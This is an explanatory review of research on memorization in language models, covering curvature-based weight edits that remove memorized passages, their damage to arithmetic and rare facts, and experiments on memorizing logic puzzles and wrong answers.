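A and G each have a set of characteristic directions, called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which is large if the recorded numbers vary a lot along that direction. Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ. Each pair defines one component of W, which detects vⱼ in the input and adds uᵢ to the output. Its curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ, so it is high when vⱼ is strong in the inputs and the loss is sensitive to uᵢ. The edited matrix is

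W_edited = Σ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs (i, j) in S

Here uᵢvⱼᵀ is a component of the original matrix W, and the number uᵢᵀ W vⱼ is its strength. Summing the terms for all pairs would give back W, but S contains only the pairs to keep. The researchers choose these by ranking all pairs by λᵢ × μⱼ and taking them from the top until they account for a share ρ of the total curvature.

For example, if the eigenvalues of G are 3 and 1 and those of A are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. With ρ = 60%, S contains only the first component, which has 12 of the 20, and the other three are deleted.

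Merullo and colleagues used ρ = 60% on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. They chose these settings by trying different combinations on passages they knew the model had memorized, so in practice the method needed some examples of memorized text.

Before deleting anything, the researchers checked whether the flat directions responded more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text. At the input to layer 22's MLP block, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

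### How much the edited model could still recite

The researchers collected passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens when given the first 64. They used half of these passages to tune the methods and the other half to test them. They also tested the methods on 512 historical quotations that they had not used for tuning. For each quotation, the model had to produce the last eight tokens.

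They compared the curvature edit with two others. BalancedSubnet, an existing method, takes a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on those passages but stays low on ordinary text. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to split a matrix into components ranked by how strongly each amplifies its input. It deletes the weakest components and needs no text to find them.

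| | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The curvature edit raised it by 20%, so the edited model was noticeably worse at predicting text in general.

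BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed text similar to the passages on its list, while the other two edits also suppressed the quotations. BalancedSubnet often replaced a memorized passage with nonsense, such as the word "measure" repeated many times. The curvature-edited model usually wrote something coherent instead.

The SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so removing recitation from this model didn't require measuring curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings overlap because a matrix amplifies common inputs most, though they didn't test this directly. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

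Exact recitation is a fragile measure because a single wrong token counts as failure. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce a 48-token passage only about 3% of the time. But the curvature edit caused more than occasional token errors. On average, turning the edited model's continuation back into the original took changes amounting to about 70% of its length. The edited model still got at least three-quarters of the text right for only 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations.

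The edited model still recited some text nearly unchanged. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it added "London" after "Privet Drive", then continued almost as in the book. It also continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Moving the start or end of the prompt recovered more memorized text, raising the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

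### Facts, arithmetic and logic after the edit

The researchers then gave the edited model a wide range of other tests. Its scores were 95 to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93 to 99% on open-book questions, 74 to 86% on closed-book questions, and 66 to 74% on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of these tests. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 tasks, including the Boolean and arithmetic ones in the table.

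| Test | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, average | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

The TriviaQA results are the best evidence that the edit damaged stored facts in particular. The model lost 13 percentage points on the closed-book version but only 4 with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, so it could still use information from a passage.

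The edit damaged rare facts most. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country or the chief executive of a company. Accuracy on the most common kinds changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of these kinds by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Greater damage to rare facts is expected, because a fact that appears in few texts contributes little to the average curvature. It also fits Feldman's argument that limiting memorization should hurt most on rare cases.

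The logic results are less impressive than the percentages make them seem. The unedited model scored 34.8% on tracking three shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 33%, and 54% on judging whether an argument is valid, where guessing would give 50%. It could barely do either task before the edit, so there was little ability for the edit to remove. The gain on Boolean expressions is about 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance.

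Merullo and colleagues give one Boolean problem as an example of improved reasoning. Asked to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", the unedited model answered "True" and the edited model correctly answered "False". But the edited model made two mistakes in its working. It grouped the expression as if "or" came before "and", and it evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. It then combined that wrong result with "False" and happened to get the right answer.

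Tasks the model could do before the edit provide better evidence. Its scores hardly changed, going from 82.4% to 82.8% on a task about who is lying and from 58.4% to 58.0% on reasoning about colored objects. These tasks are simple by current standards, though, so the results provide little evidence about long proofs or difficult programming. Goodfire lists more advanced mathematics in more capable models as an open question.

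### Why the edit damages arithmetic

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. The unedited model then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same explanation, except that it gave the total as 220.

Goodfire thinks arithmetic slips like this explain most of the drop on math tests. That is plausible, given how far the score on multistep arithmetic fell, but the paper doesn't count how many of the new GSM8K errors are arithmetic slips. The drop on GSM8K is about 300 of the test's 1,319 problems. Giving the edited model a calculator would show how many of those it can still set up correctly.

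If the slips do explain the drop, the edit has separated planning a solution from doing the sums. Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for why the sums depend on the same flat components as memorized text. The model may have memorized sums, much as people memorize multiplication tables, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that most text doesn't need. In the second case, deleting flat components would damage a real skill.

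A model with 7 billion weights could easily store the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. But Ruis and colleagues found that when Cohere's models had seen the intermediate sums in a problem, the documents containing them had little influence on the answer.

Researchers have also found direct evidence that models have mechanisms for addition. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from May 2026, describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. In an experiment described by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, researchers gave models all 10,000 of those additions and examined their activations. The numbers formed repeating patterns, including one with a period of 10 that tracks the last digit and one with a period of 2 that separates odd from even. A circle with ten positions works for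 any last digit, so a model that adds this way doesn't need to store each sum separately.

A mechanism like this could easily break. *The Shape of Addition* attributes many off-by-one errors to noise in the model's internal representation of the carried digit, which can push a value over the threshold for the next digit. The model may still represent the correct parts of the sum internally when it writes the wrong answer. This explanation may not cover the sheep total, which was wrong by 40, but an edit that removes part of the mechanism could also cause larger errors.

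Arithmetic also suffers when researchers remove parts of a model for reasons unrelated to memorization. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted a quarter of the layers of several models to make them smaller. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying six eggs each, then wrote 32 × 6 = 364. On problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model only had to produce a single digit, average accuracy across three model families fell to 29%. Further training recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

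Other ways of shrinking a model show a similar pattern. *UniComp* (2026) compared pruning, lower-precision weights and training smaller copies. It found that, after compression, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B kept most of their scores on MMLU and similar tests but lost much more on GSM8K and other reasoning tests.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the curvature edit's damage to factual recall. The compression study's knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and the curvature edit did little harm on that kind of test either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the edited model's history score fell only from 34.7% to 33.1%, and its psychology score rose by a point, but its math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. Recognizing a fact among several options may need less precise storage than producing it unaided. The multiple-choice questions may also cover more common facts.

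BalancedSubnet's results rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that any edit of this size breaks arithmetic. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but the model kept 90% of its GSM8K score and 98% of its closed-book TriviaQA score. A model can therefore stop reciting many training passages and keep most of its arithmetic ability. However, BalancedSubnet left 60% of the quotations intact, so it may have preserved arithmetic partly because it removed less memorized text.

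Merullo and colleagues also found that arithmetic problems activated the flat components much more than ordinary text did, while open-book questions activated them less. This helps explain which tasks the edit damaged, but it fits both explanations, because memorized sums and a rarely used mechanism for calculating would both depend on components that are inactive on most text. Evidence from other studies favors damage to a fragile mechanism as the cause of at least part of the loss, though the researchers say they can only speculate about the cause.

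### Recitation and general language ability

The damage might also have been hard to avoid because reciting text uses a model's ordinary language skills. To study this, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training two copies of each partly trained Pythia model. They trained one copy on the original data and the other on the same data with added passages, repeated at controlled intervals. The passages came from web pages newer than Pythia's training text, so the first copy could not have been trained on them.

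Models from later in training memorized longer stretches, even though they saw the passages equally often. They also usually memorized normal text better than the same tokens in a random order. Better knowledge of language seems to make a passage easier to store, since the order should matter less if a model stored passages as arbitrary strings.

A single exposure had little effect. In a batch of 128 texts, the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorized about 12 tokens of a normal passage. It memorized only about five tokens of shuffled text at any batch size. These results don't fit Karpathy's description of models reciting random characters after one or two exposures, although larger models may memorize more.

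The researchers then looked inside a pair of 160-million-parameter models. About a quarter of the tokens in the memorized passages were ones that the copy without the passages also predicted correctly. For the rest, they copied internal activations from the model that had memorized the passage into the one that hadn't. They wanted to know whether the second model's own components could turn those activations into the memorized token. For each component they calculated

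R = (p_in − p_none) ÷ (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of trials in which the second model produced the memorized token. For p_in, its own component processed the copied input. For p_out, the researchers also copied the component's output from the first model. For p_none, the component received no copied input. If p_in were 40%, p_out 60% and p_none 10%, R would be (40 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 0.6. The second model's component would then produce 60% of the increase that the first model's output produced, even though it was never trained on the passage.

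R was above 0.5 for most components but around 0.3 for a few in the early layers, which probably store some of the passage-specific information. The copied activations could make the second model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model rebuilds a memorized passage token by token, using general language skills for much of it. They expected it would be very difficult to remove memorized text without making the model worse.

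They also tested three existing removal methods on the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. After two of the methods, the model could still recite 22% of the passages in full from the original prompts. Trying many slightly altered prompts raised this to 56%. The third method, which switches off individual neurons, prevented recitation better but often made the model repeat itself.

Merullo and colleagues got further than those methods, but their results don't refute Huang's conclusion. They agree that memorized text is probably spread widely through the network, and add that memorized passages tend to depend on flat components, wherever those are. Removing these components stops most recitation, even if the rest of the process uses general skills, because one missing step is enough to disrupt it. The 20% rise in perplexity and the losses in factual recall and arithmetic show that memorization was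 far from cleanly separated from other abilities.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that when models were trained on text they had generated themselves, verbatim recall fell and their other abilities improved rather than declined. The researchers did not specify anything to forget. They propose that this training strengthens widely shared patterns, which then compete with individual passages for the same capacity. If so, recitation may depend on general language skills, but not the reverse.

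### Curvature edits in other models

Removing memorized material can improve a model when the material is wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the pictures. Before the curvature edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Most of the facts that the language model OLMo lost were presumably correct, so it had less to gain.

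In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) extended the method to small models, where they could calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all of its accuracy on ordinary pictures but recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the noise images from the ordinary pictures in this way.

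The data used to measure curvature also mattered. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the pictures wrong labels. When they measured curvature across the whole network using only correctly labeled pictures, the most curved directions favored the true labels. When they included the mislabeled pictures, the most curved directions no longer clearly separated true labels from wrong ones.

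Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. With only a few rules in the training data, the models first learned to handle new rules, then got worse at them as they memorized the training rules. Deleting flat directions from an MLP block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules, while the same edit to an attention layer made performance worse. These experiments support the general idea, but Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may change in larger models.

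Researchers could test the arithmetic result by measuring curvature on a sample of text with more arithmetic. Curvature depends on which texts they average over, so this sample should make the components for arithmetic less flat. An edit based on it might then remove memorized passages without harming the model's arithmetic.

Two other groups use flat directions to add material. *CrispEdit* (2026) edits a model's knowledge only along these directions, so that the edits interfere less with its existing abilities. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *CurvDelta* when training a model on new tasks. They measured curvature on 256 web documents, then trained models on 100,000 math examples, allowing changes only in directions that were flat for the web text. These models were competitive in math with models trained by other methods and kept more of their general knowledge. Directions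 that ordinary text hardly uses can therefore hold both memorized passages and mathematical skills.

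## Memorizing logic puzzles while learning to solve new ones

Deleting memorized text from a trained model also damages other abilities, so it is hard to isolate the effect of memorization that way. Researchers can instead give a model new problems to memorize and check whether it gets better or worse at problems it hasn't seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with logic puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Their models memorized many of the puzzles while getting better at solving new ones.

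### A two-person puzzle

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. In one of the paper's examples, Oliver claims that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, while Jacob claims that they are either both knights or both knaves.

Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two are different kinds, so Jacob's claim is false, but knights never lie. If Jacob is a knave, they are the same kind, so his claim is true, but knaves never tell the truth. Neither case works, so Oliver must be a knight. His own claim is then true, which makes Jacob a knave.

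Changing one word makes Oliver claim that he is a knight and Jacob is a *knight*. Oliver is still a knight, because the argument about him used only Jacob's claim, but now Jacob must be one too. The second puzzle is no harder than the first, but someone who only remembers the first answer will get it wrong.

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight people and checks that each has exactly one solution. It can also replace one person's statement, or a single part of it, so that the answer changes but the difficulty stays about the same. There are roughly 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles at the complexity they used, so a model can't solve new ones by memorizing them all. Guessing gets all eight people right once in 256 attempts on average.

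### The memorization score

The researchers measure memorization by how often a model solves a puzzle but fails the changed version:

memorization score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after the change) ÷ all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change, its score is (90 − 40) ÷ 100 = 50%. A low score can mean that the model reasons reliably or that it solves hardly any puzzles, so the score is only informative alongside accuracy.

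A model that reasons unreliably can also get a positive score without having memorized anything. If it had a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, it would solve about 50 of 100 and then fail about 25 of those 50 after the change, for a score of 25%. That is the highest score random failures of this kind can produce when the two versions are equally hard, so a score of 50% needs another explanation.

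### Training on answers or on worked steps

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini separately on each puzzle size. They used 1,000 training puzzles per size, except for two-person puzzles, where they used 200 because so few are possible. They trained some models on answers alone and others on answers and worked steps. The program wrote these steps by assuming that each person in turn was a knight or a knave and backing up at each contradiction. Llama3-8B went through its puzzles 50 times, and GPT-4o-mini, which cost more to train, went through them five times.

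For some puzzle sizes, GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all of its training puzzles. Memorization scores were higher on larger puzzles and reached about 50% on puzzles with eight people. Changing a puzzle's logic hurt the models' performance more than giving the people unusual names or reordering their statements, so whatever the models had stored was not tied to the exact wording.

The models did worst when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. They solved almost none of these, which gave Llama3-8B a memorization score of about 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new definition. If so, this score mostly reflects a fixed assumption about the word "knight" rather than memorized puzzles.

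Accuracy on unseen puzzles kept rising as the models memorized more of the training set. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally also improved accuracy on puzzles with fewer or more people. Models improved even when they trained on answers alone, without being shown how to solve the puzzles. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of those with four or five people. Training on worked steps usually led to higher accuracy than training on answers alone, although Llama3-8B had trouble learning from the steps with only 1,000 examples.

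During training, both models memorized more puzzles and also reasoned more reliably. For example, suppose a model solves 20 of 100 training puzzles early on, and 5 of those 20 after the change. Later it solves 90, and 45 of those 90 after the change. Its memorization score, the share of all 100 puzzles that it solves at first but fails after the change, has risen from 15% to 45%. But the share of solved puzzles that it fails after the change has fallen from 75% to 50%.

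These results don't show that the models learned a complete method. Xie and colleagues suggest the models may have learned shortcuts that work only for some puzzles. In one failure that supports this possibility, GPT-4o-mini, after training on worked steps for 10,000 eight-person puzzles, sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles. It kept repeating that it had found no contradiction and never reached an answer.

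### Wrong answers and wrong steps

To find out what the models learned from answers alone, the researchers trained some on wrong answers. For each puzzle, they picked a random number of people, at least one, and swapped their identities. Llama3-8B still got better at new puzzles even when every training answer was wrong. The researchers suggest it learned from the identities that were still correct.

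That explanation has a weakness. If every number of swaps was equally likely, a five-person answer had only two of its five identities right on average, and the most common single answer had all five wrong. A model that learned these labels well should have done badly on new puzzles. Part of Llama3-8B's improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since it was a base model not trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, improved when half or fewer of the answers to its five-person training puzzles were wrong. When all of them were wrong, it didn't improve, and it got worse at smaller puzzles.

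GPT-4o-mini handled errors in the worked steps better. Xie and colleagues either shuffled the steps or replaced one with a step from another puzzle, but left the final answers correct. Accuracy on new puzzles rose even when every training example contained such an error, though more slowly and to a lower level than with correct steps. Shuffling the steps did more harm than replacing one. The model evidently learned something from the order of the steps as well as from the answers.

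### Looking for reasoning inside the model

A model that solves these puzzles by reasoning should represent which claims about a puzzle are true. The researchers gave Llama3-8B puzzles followed by a conclusion, such as "Oliver is a knight", and recorded the activations in each layer. They fitted a simple classifier to these activations to separate 200 correct conclusions from 200 incorrect ones. For models trained on answers alone, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate around the 14th or 15th layer. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy usually stayed below 90%. For puzzles with more people, the classifier became accurate only in later layers, as one would expect if those puzzles take more computation.

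The near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers measured it on the same 400 conclusions they used to fit the classifier. Each layer of Llama3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers, and with that many inputs a classifier can often separate 400 examples even if their labels are arbitrary. The difference between the models before and after fine-tuning is better evidence that training changed what they represent.

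Xie and colleagues also tried to predict which puzzles a model would recall and which it would reason about. They labeled each training puzzle that a model solved as "reasoning" if the model also solved the changed version, and as "memorization" if it didn't. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart, and measured how often a classifier ranked a random puzzle from one group above a random puzzle from the other, where chance is 50%.

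The researchers used classifiers to predict which three-person puzzles a model had memorized. Classifiers based on the words and length of the text scored 63% for models trained on answers and 79% for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked steps. Length was one of the useful clues. For Llama3-8B, a classifier based on the model's own activations scored 70%, compared with 63% from the text. There is some regularity in which puzzles a model memorizes, but the researchers didn't find a clear rule.

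### Does memorization cause the improvement?

With each pass through the training puzzles, a model can both memorize more answers and learn more of the method for solving them. Memorization and accuracy on new puzzles could therefore rise together even if memorizing the answers did nothing to improve accuracy. Comparing models that have memorized equally well but differ in accuracy on new puzzles helps separate the effect of memorizing from that of learning the method.

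In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Google's Gemma2 9B on worked solutions to GSM8K and to MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They varied the learning rate, training length and amount of data. Several of the models reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems but had very different accuracy on new ones.

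A math problem has one right answer but many correct solutions, so the researchers could distinguish a model that solved a training problem in its own way from one that was reproducing the training solution. They counted a solution as memorized once its perplexity for the model fell below a threshold. For each problem they then calculated

pre-memorization accuracy = the smaller of (best accuracy so far while the solution was not memorized) and (current accuracy)

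Suppose a model solves one training problem in 30% of its attempts after the first pass and 80% after the second, and solves another in 10% and then 20%. After the third pass it has memorized both solutions and gets both problems right every time, but its pre-memorization accuracies are 80% and 20%, which average 50%.

The average of this number over a whole training set was very close to the model's accuracy on new problems. Across training runs, it accounted for 94% and 95% of the variation in Llama's test accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and 97% and 88% of the variation in Gemma's. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best prediction, which inflates these figures somewhat, but a threshold chosen on one to three training runs also worked well on the others.

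The close match is partly expected, because a training problem whose solution the model hasn't yet memorized is a lot like a new problem. The result also shows that memorizing the solutions afterwards made little difference to accuracy on new problems, which stayed near the level the models had reached without copying while training accuracy kept climbing toward 100%.

Pre-memorization accuracy also predicted which individual problems the models would struggle with when they couldn't follow the memorized wording. Kang and colleagues made the models depart from that wording by starting their solutions with "First" or "We know that", and accuracy fell much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy. When they focused on these problems in collecting new training data, they needed only half to two-thirds as much data to reach the same test accuracy as with random selection.

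Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed the pressure to memorize directly and kept the model, data and number of updates the same. They trained models to minimize

(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss magnifies the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, which increases the penalty when a wrong token outranks the correct one. A higher α therefore pushes the model harder to reproduce its training text. The researchers added 50 questions and answers from each of five science and commonsense benchmarks to the training data, and kept 950 others from each for testing.

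As α rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the 50 seen questions increased for all six models on all five benchmarks, by about 3 to 38 percentage points. Accuracy on the unseen questions hardly changed, so the extra memorization neither helped nor hurt. But unlike 1,000 logic puzzles, 50 assorted questions have no common method for a model to discover. The result is evidence against the idea that memorizing examples automatically improves reasoning, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in Xie's experiments.

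Repeating examples can help, even though it normally increases memorization. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on long worked solutions to math problems. With the same number of updates, training on 2,500 solutions eight times each led to 62% accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 60% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% and 47% for training on 20,000 solutions once each. Training on all 20,000 solutions eight times, in larger batches, gave even better results.

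Ren and colleagues think that long solutions are hard to learn in one pass. Performance outside mathematics often fell early in training and recovered later, so researchers who stopped early would have concluded that the model couldn't generalize. Performance declined broadly only when the model trained for 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

A closer fit to the training data does not produce the improvement either. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on two sets of correct solutions to the same problems. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a much lower training loss than those trained on gpt-oss-120b's, but did worse on reasoning benchmarks.

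These experiments suggest that memorization mostly accompanies the improvement in solving new puzzles. Through repeated practice, models learn the method and also memorize the answers.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

If that is right, a training method that provides no answers to copy should improve reasoning with less memorization. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers.

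One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included these new values. The other task is street navigation, with compass directions in training and instructions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images. The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already undergone some fine-tuning, and gave each method the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage of games won, or of correct navigation steps, under the new rules.

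| Task | Starting model | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse under the new rules in every case, while reinforcement learning made them better, though only by 3 or 4 points in the card game. Reinforcement learning still required some fine-tuning first, because the original model gave rambling answers that the program couldn't score. After too much fine-tuning, though, reinforcement learning couldn't undo the model's reliance on the old rules.

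Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They told a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that the face cards had new values but scored its answers by the old ones. It won 68% of these games, almost the same as the 71% it won under the training rules. The model could still play the game, but it ignored the card values in its instructions because they had never changed during training.

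This is a different kind of memorization from storing the answer to a particular hand. It might also explain why Xie's models failed when knights became liars, since all their training puzzles had defined knights the same way.

Lin and colleagues then varied the card values during training, added worked steps, or did both. The table shows the percentage of games that the same Llama model won.

| Training | Old rules | Face cards all worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
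|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked steps | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| Worked steps, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varying the rules was enough when the face cards were worth 5, but hardly helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test. Worked steps accounted for most of the improvement on that test. With both changes, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning on everything except five-card hands. The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models were imitating worked steps from another model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning.

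*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that ran the original puzzle experiments, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. The model's accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which it had not trained on, rose from 1% to 67%. Its score on AIME competition mathematics problems also more than doubled. Larger reasoning models available at the time could already solve most of the eight-person puzzles, with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each solving 83%. The two groups report very different results for OpenAI's earlier o1, 20% in *Logic-RL* and 86% in the original paper.

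*Logic-RL* also used the memorization score, comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning the same model on the shortest of its own correct answers. Fine-tuning quickly raised the memorization score on the training puzzles but improved accuracy on new puzzles only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy far more, while the memorization score rose very little or fell. A model can therefore learn to solve these puzzles without the heavy memorization seen in the original experiments. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of fine-tuning, because the model initially solved few of the larger puzzles, which left few correct answers to train on.

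Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent memorization. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used it to train six open models on factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so if a model wrongly wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona and then answered the question correctly, training reinforced the false statement too. Throughout training, the researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions based on such statements. The models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose false statements from rewarded answers, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions that were not in training. On trivia questions, whether the model had retracted the statement before answering made almost no difference.

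Models normally make and reject wrong guesses while solving a logic puzzle. Remembering such a guess does little harm because the next puzzle has different people and statements. A false fact about Everest can do more harm, since the model may use it again. Reinforcement learning can also bring out answers a model had already memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding incorrect answers raised a Qwen model's scores on math tests that had leaked into its training data, because the model became better at recalling the leaked answers.

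## What happens inside a model that memorizes wrong answers

A model that gives the right answer to a problem from its training data may have remembered the answer or worked it out, but one that repeats a wrong answer from that data almost certainly remembered it. Researchers have already used wrong answers to logic puzzles to study what models learn from training on answers alone. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses wrong answers to test whether a model that recalls an answer skips the reasoning or still carries it out.

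### Two tasks with deliberate mistakes

The first task is to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The researchers made 40,000 sums for training and 10,000 for testing, then gave 5% of the training sums wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so correct addition could not produce any of its digits. For example, 3012 + 2473 might have the answer 7143 instead of 5485.

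The second task involves invented people. The training text contains facts such as "Adam's mentor is Drew" and "Drew has a crush on Helen", along with multi-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Of the 8,000 questions, the researchers used 6,400 for training and 1,600 for testing. They replaced the answer with a random person in 5% of the training questions.

The models were small transformers trained from scratch, with four layers for addition and eight for the questions about people. They went through their training data hundreds of times, so they had many chances to memorize the wrong answers. Results were similar when 2% or 10% of the addition answers were wrong, and when 10% of the answers about people were wrong.

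### The correct answer comes first

By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong training answers, even though it had never seen the correct answers. It did about as well on unseen sums. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers it had been trained on. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly all the unseen sums right. The model for questions about people changed in a similar way, although it never answered all the mislabeled questions correctly.

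This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's accuracy on training problems before it memorizes them predicts its accuracy on new ones.

Within the finished model, the correct answer also appears before the memorized wrong one. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the model's last step turns this list into an answer. The logit lens applies that last step after an earlier layer, which shows what the answer would be if the model stopped there. For sums with memorized wrong answers, stopping just before the last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong one about 10% of the time. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

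For the questions about people, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the correct person from the residual stream. Partway through the network, the classifier was right on more than 30% of the mislabeled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. So in many cases the model had computed something about the correct answer, though this alone doesn't show that it used that information to recall the wrong answer.

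### One wrong sum, step by step

One training example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, but the correct answer is 7564. In the first layer, attention heads, which move information between tokens, collect the first digits, 3 and 4, and the second digits, 5 and 0. Later layers use this information at the equals sign to choose the first digit of the answer.

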